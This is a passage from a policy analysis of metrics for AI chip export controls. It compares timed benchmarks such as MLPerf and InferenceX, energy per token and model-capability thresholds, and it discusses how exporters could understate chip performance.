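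The same system can score quite differently in different scenarios. In the round before September's, Nvidia tested DeepSeek-R1 on a system with 288 chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives 2,494,310 tokens per second in the offline scenario and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, or about 8,660 and 5,400 per chip.

Before MLCommons publishes a round, the companies inspect one another's submissions and can object to them. They must provide their code, and the rules forbid tricks such as storing answers between runs or recognising the benchmark. Results can be quite repeatable under this system. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, nine of AMD's partners submitted results within 4 percent of AMD's own. The partners probably relied on AMD's software, however, so their agreement doesn't show how fast the chips would be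 with someone else's software.

Companies also choose which tests to enter. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that in the same round, Google submitted no result for its AI chip, the TPU, and AMD submitted none for DeepSeek-R1. AMD led on DeepSeek-R1 in September, but it used 512 chips while Nvidia used 288. An export rule would have to require companies to run a given test and convert system totals to scores per chip.

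In November 2026, MLCommons introduced another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which reports results for many batch sizes instead of one. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 requests in progress, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. A regulator could set a threshold at one batch size or at several. Using several would make it harder to design a chip that is slow only at the batch size the rule tests.

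For training, MLPerf measures the time a system takes to bring a model to a target accuracy, so fast arithmetic doesn't improve the result if it trains the model badly. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, some from its own TPUs and others from Nvidia chips, so at least two quite different kinds of processor can run the benchmark.

### How InferenceX does it

SemiAnalysis runs its own inference benchmark, InferenceX, instead of collecting results from manufacturers. It repeats the tests as software changes and plots total throughput against speed per user. The older scenarios use fixed input and output lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

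The third version, announced in August in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), adds a workload based on AI agents that write software. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the workload comes from coding sessions that users agreed to share. The published data omits the sessions' text and code but keeps the length and timing of each request and the amount of earlier text it reuses. The median prompt has about 140,000 tokens, most of which the system can read from its cache. This workload gives a chip with a lot of memory an advantage that wouldn't show up in a test with short, unrelated prompts.

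Anyone can inspect the logs, and SemiAnalysis checks the accuracy of every result. It mostly uses standard software that customers can download, rather than versions tuned for the benchmark. Buyers can therefore see what performance to expect, but regulators who used the results for export controls could underestimate what a skilled company would get from the same chip.

InferenceX is more independent than MLPerf, but it still depends on manufacturers. Patel and colleagues thank Nvidia for providing systems and its engineers for helping to optimise the tests, and they thank AMD's engineers for similar work. A company that wanted a low score could stop helping. The second version of InferenceX also covered only the "western" models of Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which presumably excludes the H20. Scores for chips designed for China would matter most to a regulator, but those chips are the least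 likely to have independent results.

The workloads also change quickly. SemiAnalysis has already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main tests because newer models have replaced it. Benchmark publishers can switch models freely, but a legal threshold of 500 tokens per second on one model has no obvious equivalent on the next. If the regulator kept the old model, the test would gradually stop representing how people use the chips.

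### NeuroBench and neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of biological brains. Many have artificial neurons that exchange brief signals, called spikes, only when their inputs change enough. Such a chip may do very little work on a quiet sound recording and much more on a noisy one, so its peak operation count is a poor guide to its performance.

Researchers from universities and companies developed NeuroBench to compare such hardware with ordinary processors. One part evaluates algorithms independently of any chip, on measures such as accuracy, memory use and the number of operations that involve non-zero values. Another part tests complete systems, and its first tasks were to identify where a sound was recorded, such as a park or an airport, and to solve an optimisation problem in which many yes-or-no choices affect one another.

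Unlike MLPerf's closed division, NeuroBench fixes the task but not the model. A neuromorphic chip can run a spiking neural network while a conventional chip runs another kind of model, and NeuroBench scores both on accuracy, speed and energy use. This makes the comparison fairer to unusual hardware, but the score also depends on how well the algorithm is designed. If one team finds an equally accurate network half the size, its chip may look twice as fast.

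The NeuroBench tasks are also far smaller than running a large language model. A chip that classifies sounds quickly on a tiny battery may lack the memory to store 70 billion weights. A high NeuroBench score would therefore be weak evidence that a chip belongs in the same control category as an H100.

### Can every technology take the test?

The case for timing as a metric is that it treats all technologies alike. Export controls are concerned with what a chip can do for AI, so its output is what matters, and any chip that produces output can be timed, whether it computes with digital circuits, voltages or light. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), an MLCommons announcement in insideHPC, similarly calls the organization's own benchmark "architecture-neutral".

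The claim about output is largely right, provided that the regulator specifies the output. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), also from Epoch AI, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If the index is accurate, regulators who watched only operation counts would have missed much of the growth. But the index measures inference, and it may be a poor guide to how well a chip trains models.

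The claim that any chip can be timed is much weaker, because a chip may be unable to run the chosen model. One of Groq's first LPUs, for example, has far too little memory to hold gpt-oss-120B by itself, so it would produce zero tokens per second. In a chain of LPUs long enough to hold a large model, each chip contributes a respectable share of the total throughput. The chip's score would therefore depend on whether the examiner had a single sample or several racks.

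For some chips, no number of samples would help. An analog chip may support only the operations in older image-recognition networks, or a manufacturer may build one model's weights permanently into the circuits. The regulator could let each chip run a model that suits it, as NeuroBench does, but would then need a conversion rate between tokens from different models. A token from a model with 8 billion weights is usually much easier to produce than one from a model with 800 billion, and usually less valuable.

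Other chips, even some from large companies, could run the model in principle but have no working software. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that the current official version of vLLM ran into "hard errors" on the MI355X, so they had to use an older version that AMD had modified. TileRT supports only a few models because its developers have to plan nearly every step of a model's computation in advance. SemiAnalysis says specialised chips from companies such as Groq and Cerebras have a similar problem, since supporting a new kind of model can require a lot of engineering.

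A regulator has no good way to score a chip that fails to run the reference workload. Scoring it as zero would exempt any chip with unfinished software and reward manufacturers for finishing the software after export. Refusing to classify it would delay new and possibly harmless technology until someone wrote software for it. Timing a reference workload is therefore neutral among technologies that already run it well, such as GPUs and TPUs, but least helpful for unfamiliar hardware, which is the reason people want a neutral metric.

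### When the exporter wants a low score

Benchmark rules are designed for companies that want high scores. MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy so that companies can't speed up a model by ruining its answers, and a latency limit so that they can't use enormous batches. Rivals also look for exaggerated results. An exporter who needs to stay below a threshold wants a low score, and these rules do nothing to stop it from understating its hardware's performance.

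A company can easily lower a score without breaking any rule or falsifying anything. It can use an old version of the software, choose a poor batch size, or divide the model among too many chips. An auditor who repeated the run with the same code would get the same low figure, so reproducibility would not protect against this.

A timed result is a lower limit on what a chip can do. A chip that produces 600 tokens per second under the stated conditions is clearly capable of 500. If it produces only 200, the hardware may be slow, or the tester may have put little effort into making it run fast. TPP does not have this weakness, because bad software cannot lower it.

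Commercial pressure to publish impressive results gives some protection. It gives much less for a chip made for one restricted market, because the manufacturer can show the chip's real performance privately to a few large customers.

### From 212 to 943 tokens per second

Even an honestly measured score can change a lot after a product goes on sale, as the MI355X shows. The main test vLLM reported used a 4-bit version of MiniMax M3, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000 tokens, and 128 concurrent requests.

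| Stage | Chips per copy of the model | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| First working version | 4 | 212 |
| After tuning | 4 | 717 |
| After a change of layout | 2 | 943 |

The rise from 212 to 717 is a factor of 3.4 on the same arrangement of chips, and it came from many software changes. For instance, the first version started many small programs on the chip separately, and the engineers combined them or started them together. They also stopped the software from repeatedly rearranging the same data. The hardware never changed, so the chip had been capable of this speed from the start.

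The last increase, from 717 to 943, came with a move from four chips per copy of the model to two. This reduces the time that chips spend exchanging results, but the engineers point out that comparing the new figure directly with the earlier ones is misleading. An examiner would still have to account for the change, because a buyer can choose either layout.

The MI355X would have scored well below a limit of 500 tokens per second at first and well above it after the tuning. If a company had exported 100,000 of these chips on the basis of the first score, the tuning would have let them do as much work as 338,000 chips at the original speed, and the buyers would have downloaded it for free.

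The first tests were also a poor guide to which precision to use. On the original software, the 4-bit version of the model was slower than the 8-bit version, at 212 tokens per second against 298. After tuning on four chips, the 4-bit version was faster, at 717 against 624.

Software updates tend to speed up new chips the most. Patel and colleagues found that between December 2025 and January 2026, AMD's software for another model became up to twice as fast on the MI355X. The H200 showed no change over four months in one set of tests, because its software had been good from the start and already ran close to the chip's theoretical limit. Nvidia's scores on some MLPerf tests improved by up to 1.6 times between the April and September 2026 rounds. Timed scores are therefore fairly stable for a mature product, but a regulator has to classify a chip before its first export, when its software is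 usually at its worst.

### Software that recognises the test

Deliberate tricks could distort a score further, as an episode from outside export control shows. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used tests of processors. In 2024 it disqualified many published results for Intel processors because Intel's compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, contained an optimisation that relied on prior knowledge of one of the test programs. The optimisation raised the score but would have done little for most other software.

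In 2021, Nvidia used the same basic idea to limit new gaming cards, because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to get them. The new cards detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and roughly halved the speed of those calculations. Nvidia then accidentally published a driver (the software that controls the card) without the limit for one model. Miners found partial workarounds for other models, and by 2022 they had tools that restored full speed.

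An exporter could combine the two methods. A driver could recognise the reference model and run it slowly but run the customer's own models at full speed, so the customer would not need to remove the limit. Alternatively, the driver could slow all language models, and the customer could replace that driver after delivery.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is an example closer to AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Nvidia's driver prevented these cards from exchanging data directly, a feature the company reserved for data-centre products. In 2024, a small company called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that enabled it. A test with Nvidia's driver would have understated how well a group of these cards could work together.

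### Measuring what restricted hardware can achieve

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that hardware thresholds are losing their value because software keeps improving. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20 chips. The training code used several methods to save memory and reduce delays, such as 16-bit arithmetic and dividing the model's data among many chips.

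This is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but it doesn't show how many chips or how much time Tencent needed. The paper also says the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, whereas its peak arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. If Tencent needed several times as many chips, the threshold was still a substantial burden.

Under the proposed alternative, the government would identify uses of AI that threaten public safety and maintain up-to-date benchmarks for those uses. It would then train its own models on restricted hardware and see how well they did. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating this periodically, as MLPerf does.

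The results would measure a model's abilities rather than a product's speed, so they would not classify any particular chip, but officials could use them to see when a threshold had become too generous. The government would also have no reason to seek a low score. However, its engineers might be less skilled than Tencent's or have less time, and would then still underestimate what the hardware could do.

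### Making a low score harder to obtain

A rule could use the best result anyone has achieved with any software, as long as the run met the stated conditions and others could repeat it. The rule for TPP similarly uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims. An exporter would gain nothing from submitting a bad run if a customer, a rival or a benchmark organisation had already published a better one. The MI355X's score would have risen to 943 as soon as that result was available.

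The approach works best for popular chips. Outsiders may not have tried to tune a new chip, and its manufacturer could keep its best software private until the chip had been classified. The rule could require the manufacturer to hand over all its software for the chip, including unfinished versions, and penalise it if much faster software appeared soon afterwards. But an outside group might write the faster software without the manufacturer's help, so a higher score would not prove that the manufacturer had hidden anything.

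Retesting would partly solve this problem. A regulator could repeat the test every six months, or whenever a public result exceeded the threshold, and apply the new score to later shipments, but it could not recover chips already exported. Manufacturers would also risk building chips that later needed an export licence, as happened with the H20 in 2025.

Another option is to add a margin for future improvement. If new chips often become three times as fast, the regulator could multiply their first scores by three. The MI355X's initial 212 would become 636, above the hypothetical limit of 500. The same margin would be far too large for the H200, so the margin would have to shrink as a chip's software matured, and officials would need a way to judge that maturity.

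The regulator could also choose from ten models on the day of the test, so that a driver written to recognise only one of them would be of little use. But a basic requirement of a control list is that exporters can tell in advance whether a product needs a licence, and an unpredictable test would make that harder. Publishing all ten models and using the highest score would be more predictable, but it would take more work, and a driver could be written to recognise all ten.

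Finally, the examiner can compare a measured score with the roofline bound. For one user of GLM-5 at 8 bits, an eight-chip B200 server has to read about 42 gigabytes for each token, and its combined memory bandwidth is 64 terabytes per second. The bound is therefore about 1,500 tokens per second. TileRT reached 494 with short prompts, while the best conventional software on any GPU in the same 8-bit comparison reached 136. From a gap this large, the examiner can infer that better software might raise the score.

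A chip can exceed the bound through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the chip can produce more than one token each time it reads the weights. Scoring chips by the bound would also make the score depend on memory bandwidth and operation counts again. It would be safer to let a high timing score bring a chip under control, but not let a low score exempt a chip whose specifications suggest it could be much faster.

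## Energy per inference

Energy per inference is the energy a chip needs to produce one answer or one token at a stated quality and speed. An examiner who times a chip on a reference workload can measure the electricity it uses in the same run. A regulator could control chips that need less than a set amount, because a more efficient chip produces more tokens from the same power supply.

### Joules per token

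A watt is one joule per second, so

joules per token = average power in watts ÷ tokens per second.

The same chip's energy per inference can vary widely. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each user had a conversation of about 16,000 tokens.

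| Users | Power (W) | Total tokens per second | Joules per token | Milliseconds between one user's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 461 | 445 | 1.04 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 623 | 1,284 | 0.49 | 2.95 |
| 16 | 869 | 2,346 | 0.37 | 6.35 |

The joules in the table are power divided by speed, and the paper's own values are 4 to 6 percent lower. Going from one user to 16 raised output more than fivefold but slightly less than doubled the power, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch and draws a lot of power even when its arithmetic units are waiting for data. A rule that controlled chips that use less than 0.5 joules per token would cover the B300 with four users but not with one.

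Other tests found larger effects. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 on an H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared a fully loaded server of eight H100s with the same server handling one request at a time. Handling requests one at a time used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, because output fell by a factor of 11 while power fell by only a third.

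A regulator would also have to choose between measuring energy per token and energy per answer. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s. On a single B200, one 32-billion-parameter model used 95 joules per answer in ordinary conversation and 2,192 when it reasoned through problems. Most of this 23-fold difference came from longer answers, since energy per token only about doubled. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that a longer answer can use more energy in total but less per token, because it can spread fixed energy use over more tokens. Energy per token is the better choice for rating hardware because it depends less on answer length.

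### Chip, server or building

The result also depends on which equipment is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods added 0.02, and cooling and other building overheads added another 0.02. A narrower method, which mainly counts active AI chips, gave 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

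The choice of measurement boundary can also change which chip appears to use less energy. Yang and Armour compared Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop chip, with the RTX Pro 6000 graphics card. The card's reading includes memory, but the reading for the GB10's graphics processor does not. On those readings, the GB10 used 61 percent as much energy as the card, but it used 103 percent as much when the rest of its package was included.

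Measuring the whole building's energy use would not suit classification, because the exporter may not know where the chip will end up or how the owner will cool it. MLCommons excluded building overheads from its energy benchmark for a similar reason. Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark's method in *MLPerf Power* and analyse 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, from tiny sensors to training clusters. They rejected power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy its computers use, because it describes the building and they had no practical way to verify each company's figure.

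For inference in a data centre, MLPerf Power instead measures the whole server with an approved external meter for at least 60 seconds. The average result for Llama 2 70B was about 111 joules per answer, or about 0.38 joules per token at the estimated median of 292 tokens per answer. Measuring the whole server works well for comparing complete servers, but a company that exports bare chips doesn't choose the fans and ordinary processors installed with them. A regulator would have to specify a standard server or subtract the energy used by the other parts.

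### An analog chip on a power meter

Energy looks like a neutral metric because every kind of computer uses it, and an examiner can meter it from outside without knowing how the chip works. It also includes the energy used by memory access, which TPP leaves out. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

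The analog grid in the earlier examples performs a million multiply-accumulates per reading. Suppose the cells use 1 nanojoule (a billionth of a joule) per reading, the converters for the 1,000 inputs use another nanojoule, and those for the 1,000 outputs use 2. The converters then account for three quarters of the energy. The grid still uses only 4 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per multiply-accumulate. Manohararajah and Thangarasa give 246 femtojoules for an 8-bit digital circuit, based on a detailed simulation.

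A model with 70 billion parameters would fill 70,000 of these grids, which would use about 0.0003 joules per token. But the chip would also have to read the key-value cache from DRAM. For a 4,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, the cache is 1.3 gigabytes, and reading it would take 0.2 to 0.4 joules per token by Patel and Singh's figures. Those figures are for an older manufacturing process, but even if newer memory used a tenth as much energy, reading the cache would account for about 99 percent of the total.

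A manufacturer that advertised only the grids' consumption would therefore understate the chip's energy per token by a factor of at least 70. Metering the power cable would avoid this, and the examiner would not have to make the choices that left the grid's TPP and bandwidth so uncertain.

An optical processor would need a wider measurement boundary. It has converters between electrical signals and light, and its laser may sit in a separate box with its own power supply, in which case a meter on the processor would not measure the energy the laser uses.

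A chip has to run the reference model before anyone can measure its energy per token, so this metric, like a speed test, is neutral only among chips that can run that model. Patel and Singh judge that optical and neuromorphic chips are not yet ready for production use with the largest models, so many of these chips would have no score.

### Efficient chips that aren't powerful

A chip can use little energy per token without being able to do much work. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for the start-up Exstill, propose a chip that would use 0.52 millijoules per token, about 690 times less than a B300 serving the same number of users. This is an estimate from simulations, as Exstill has not built the chip. The design permanently fixes the structure of one small model in its circuits and has room for only 12 conversations. On energy alone it would rank far above the B300, although it could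 not run a 70-billion-parameter model.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to include quality in the metric by dividing a model's accuracy by the average power the chip draws. They tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, using about a million questions from real conversations and reasoning tests. The best combination of model and chip for local use in 2025 scored 5.3 times as high on this metric as the best in 2023. Accuracy rose from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, and the published scores imply that average power fell from about 290 watts to 170.

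Intelligence per watt would be a poor way to separate controlled chips from consumer products. The B200 has about 15 times the memory bandwidth of Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, but scored only 1.4 times as high when both ran the same models. A threshold would have to fit between those two scores, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that software power readings can be wrong by 10 to 15 percent, a large part of that gap. They also ran one question at a time, which understates what a B200 can do in a data centre. In a separate test, data-centre chips achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule with batches of 64 questions as with single questions.

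Dividing by watts also ignores time. If two chips draw the same power but one takes twice as long to answer, they get the same score, though the slower one uses twice the energy. SambaNova's SN40L, a data-centre chip, scored up to 1.78 times as high as the M4 Max per watt, but 6.5 to 7.4 times as high per joule.

Yang and Armour avoid combining quality and energy into one ratio because a configuration that uses little energy can score well despite poor quality. A regulator could likewise set separate conditions, for example by covering any chip that uses less than 0.5 joules per token on a 70-billion-parameter model while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. The Exstill design would be outside such a rule because it can't hold the model. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by missing just one condition, so a very fast chip that wasted energy would also be exempt.

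Another option is to multiply energy per token by the time between a user's tokens. Chip designers have used this product, called energy-delay, since the 1990s. Between one and 16 users, the B300's energy-delay varied by a factor of 1.6, while its energy per token varied by a factor of nearly 3. The score would therefore depend less on the batch size an exporter chose. It would still favour a fast chip for tiny models, so the rule would have to specify the model.

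### Efficiency in export rules

ECCN 3A090 has no threshold for energy use, and neither do the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, the two bills that would limit memory bandwidth. The closest precedent is the Japanese measure based on watts per MTOPS that a Commerce Department committee rejected around 2000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security already collects a chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP under its January 2026 rule, but sets no limit on it. The rule names four specifications for the testing laboratory to confirm, and power is not one of them.

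If the Bureau rated efficiency by dividing TPP by peak power, the result could be badly misleading for decode. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the H20 at 400. The H100 therefore has about 23 TPP per watt and the H20 about 6, which makes the H100 look nearly four times as efficient. For a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model, however, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 48 tokens per second and the H20 to 57. At full rated power, the H100 would use 14.6 joules per token and the H20 7.0. Both would probably draw less in practice, since their arithmetic units would often be idle. Tschand and colleagues warn against using rated power because it often greatly exceeds what a system consumes.

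Any fixed limit in joules would also become outdated quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption took about 15 years to double. These rates imply that peak arithmetic per watt doubled about every 1.6 years. Energy per token may not fall as fast, because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly, but ordinary products could soon fall below a limit that once covered only the best chips.

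### Scarce electricity and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The strategic case for controlling efficient chips applies where electricity is the main limit on AI. If a data centre can get 100 megawatts, its output is

tokens per second = available watts ÷ joules per token.

A data center with 100 megawatts of power can produce 250 million tokens per second if each token takes 0.4 joules, including cooling. At 0.8 joules per token, it can produce only half as many, however many chips its owner buys. Chung and colleagues note that planning, approving and building new power sources takes years, so a company with inefficient chips could not quickly make up the difference.

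A country with plenty of electricity can accept inefficient chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 suggests that China has done so. The system joins 384 Huawei Ascend 910C processors. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
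| Processors | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations per second | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give slightly larger differences of 4.1 times in total power and 2.5 times in power per operation. They argue that the higher power use doesn't limit China, which they say is short of silicon rather than electricity and has added an entire US grid's worth of generating capacity since 2011.

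The cost of the extra electricity supports this. Enough NVL72 racks to match the CloudMatrix's peak arithmetic would use about 242 kilowatts, about 317 kilowatts less than Huawei's system. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $280,000 over a year of continuous use. In Yang and Armour's comparison of four smaller Nvidia systems, chips with the same total output cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy, but only $500 to $1,700 a year to power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

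None of these CloudMatrix figures measures energy per token. For decode, the 1.8-fold gap in power per unit of memory bandwidth is probably a better guide to the gap in energy per token than the 2.3-fold gap for arithmetic. Software could narrow or widen the gap in energy per token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, Huawei claims its own software gets more tokens from each unit of peak arithmetic than SGLang does on Nvidia chips.

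Even so, the comparison is good evidence that poor efficiency did not stop Huawei from building a system with more peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's. A limit on energy per token would affect buyers with small grid connections, or battery-powered equipment, more than it would affect China's largest data centres.

### Making a chip look wasteful

As with a speed test, an exporter would want a poor score, which here means high energy per token, and wasting energy is much easier than saving it.

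One way to raise a chip's energy per inference is to raise its voltage. The energy a digital circuit uses per operation rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so 20 percent more voltage means about 44 percent more energy. The buyer could lower the voltage after delivery, as long as the chip still ran reliably at the same speed.

Slowing the clock can also raise energy per token if the voltage stays the same. An idle H100 draws about 69 watts, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models*. That idle power adds about 0.03 joules to each token at 2,000 tokens per second, but about 3.5 joules at 20 tokens per second. An exporter could also raise the measured energy per token without changing the chip, by testing with one user instead of 64. The chip's firmware could raise it too, by running pointless calculations during the test.

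An exporter could also submit a run on old software, as it could in a speed test. MLPerf results give some idea of how much energy newer software can save. Tschand and colleagues describe a system whose efficiency improved by 28 percent over four rounds of testing on the same hardware, while its speed fell by less than 1 percent. Among all pairs of results from identical data-centre hardware in successive rounds, 18 percent showed efficiency gains of more than 50 percent.

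A measured energy per token is therefore only an upper limit on what the chip needs. An examiner can compare the result of a speed test with the roofline bound. Energy also has a lower bound, the energy of the arithmetic alone, but it is too far below real results to help much. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate it as 0.89 millijoules per token for their test model, and the B300 used 391 times as much even at its most efficient setting. A deliberately wasteful chip might use 600 times the bound, and the examiner could not tell from the bound that anything was wrong.

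### What a metering protocol would have to fix

A protocol would have to specify the model, the batch size, the number of chips and the precision of the weights. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), an energy benchmark for language models, varies most of these settings because each one substantially affects energy per token. The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit weights used about 27 percent less energy than 16-bit weights on fully loaded systems. Chung and colleagues also found that 8-bit weights saved energy in large batches, but with batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used a median of 30 percent more energy than the 16-bit versions.

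The number of chips can change which product looks more efficient. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 under equal limits on the time between tokens, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 cases. In one exception, with a limit of 50 milliseconds, two H100s used 53 percent less energy than a single B200 because they could serve a batch twice as large within that limit.

Accuracy and answer length also need limits. For BERT, an older language model, Tschand and colleagues found that systems were on average half as efficient when they had to keep 99.9 percent of the model's accuracy instead of 99 percent. Yang and Armour found that generating tokens near the end of very long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating those near the start.

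The examiner should use an external meter where possible, since the chip's own power readings depend on the manufacturer's sensors and firmware. Software readings can also leave out parts of the system, as in *TokenJoule* (2026), where they exclude the separate switch chips that connect processors. The measurement should cover steady operation. Yang and Armour discard the first 10 percent and last 15 percent of each run, when the system is filling up with requests or running out of them.

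Clock speed and power limits are harder to deal with. TokenJoule locks the clock at one speed, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements, excludes machines with reduced power limits from its comparisons. Both methods make research results easier to compare, but an exporter could choose a wasteful setting as the standard one. The examiner would do better to test many settings and record the lowest energy per token at which the chip still meets the required speed and accuracy.

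Testing every combination of five clock speeds, five power limits and six batch sizes would take 150 runs. At MLPerf's minimum of one minute per run, the measurements would take only two and a half hours, plus time to prepare each run. But this search would miss any more efficient setting that the manufacturer had locked in the firmware and could unlock for the customer later.

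## Thresholds set on model capability

A model-capability threshold would control hardware according to the abilities of the AI it can train or run. Operation counts, memory bandwidth, speed tests and energy readings all describe the hardware itself, but BIS controls AI chips because of what people could do with the models those chips train and run.

### Training, running and the model itself

The name "capability threshold" can refer to three different controls, and only two of them define hardware.

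A training threshold covers hardware that could train a model of a given ability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came close to setting one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the order as setting one threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and another for data centres with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre at that limit would have about 100,000 H100s and could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

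A running threshold covers hardware that can run such a model at a useful speed, which takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

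A model control covers the model itself, usually its weights, so it can't determine whether a chip needs a licence. The United States briefly had such a control, ECCN 4E091, which is the closest BIS has come to writing model capability into the control list.

### The argument for defining chips by capability

The argument for a training or running threshold has three premises:

1. The danger of an AI chip lies in what the models it trains or runs can do.
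2. Each dangerous ability requires some minimum amount of hardware.
3. A regulator can state that minimum when an exporter classifies a chip.

If all three are true, a regulator can define a controlled chip as one that meets the minimum requirements for a dangerous ability. This definition would also apply regardless of the chip's computing paradigm.

Capability thresholds assume that danger depends on what a model can do, which is mostly right. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies its controls by what advanced models could help people do, such as build chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. But it also lists dangers that depend less on a model's ability, including mass surveillance and the calculations used to design and test weapons. In surveillance, a modest model running on thousands of chips could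 do more harm than a much more capable one running on ten, and the weapons calculations may not involve an AI model. A capability threshold would miss these uses unless the regulator added other rules for them.

### How fast the minimum falls

At any given moment, developers need some minimum amount of hardware to train a model to a given capability. That minimum keeps falling because better algorithms and training data reduce the computation required. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

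Researchers usually measure how fast the training computation needed for a given benchmark score falls by finding the models that reached that score with the least computation at each date and drawing a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also does the reverse, measuring how much scores improve over time among models with roughly equal training computation.

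The computation needed for a given ability falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, found that it fell by a factor of about 3 per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. Its median estimate is a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average of the same data gives 60. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

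Ho also gives reasons not to rely on a single estimate. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so each trend line may rest on only a handful of models, and some have given absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally good at real work. But estimates from different methods mostly agree that the minimum computation falls severalfold each year.

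Even the range from 2 to 50 makes a large difference to a threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so training that model in 90 days would require about 32,500 H100s.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | H100s needed at first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
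|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 32,500 | 16,300 | 8,100 | 4,100 |
| Factor of 10 | 32,500 | 3,250 | 325 | 33 |
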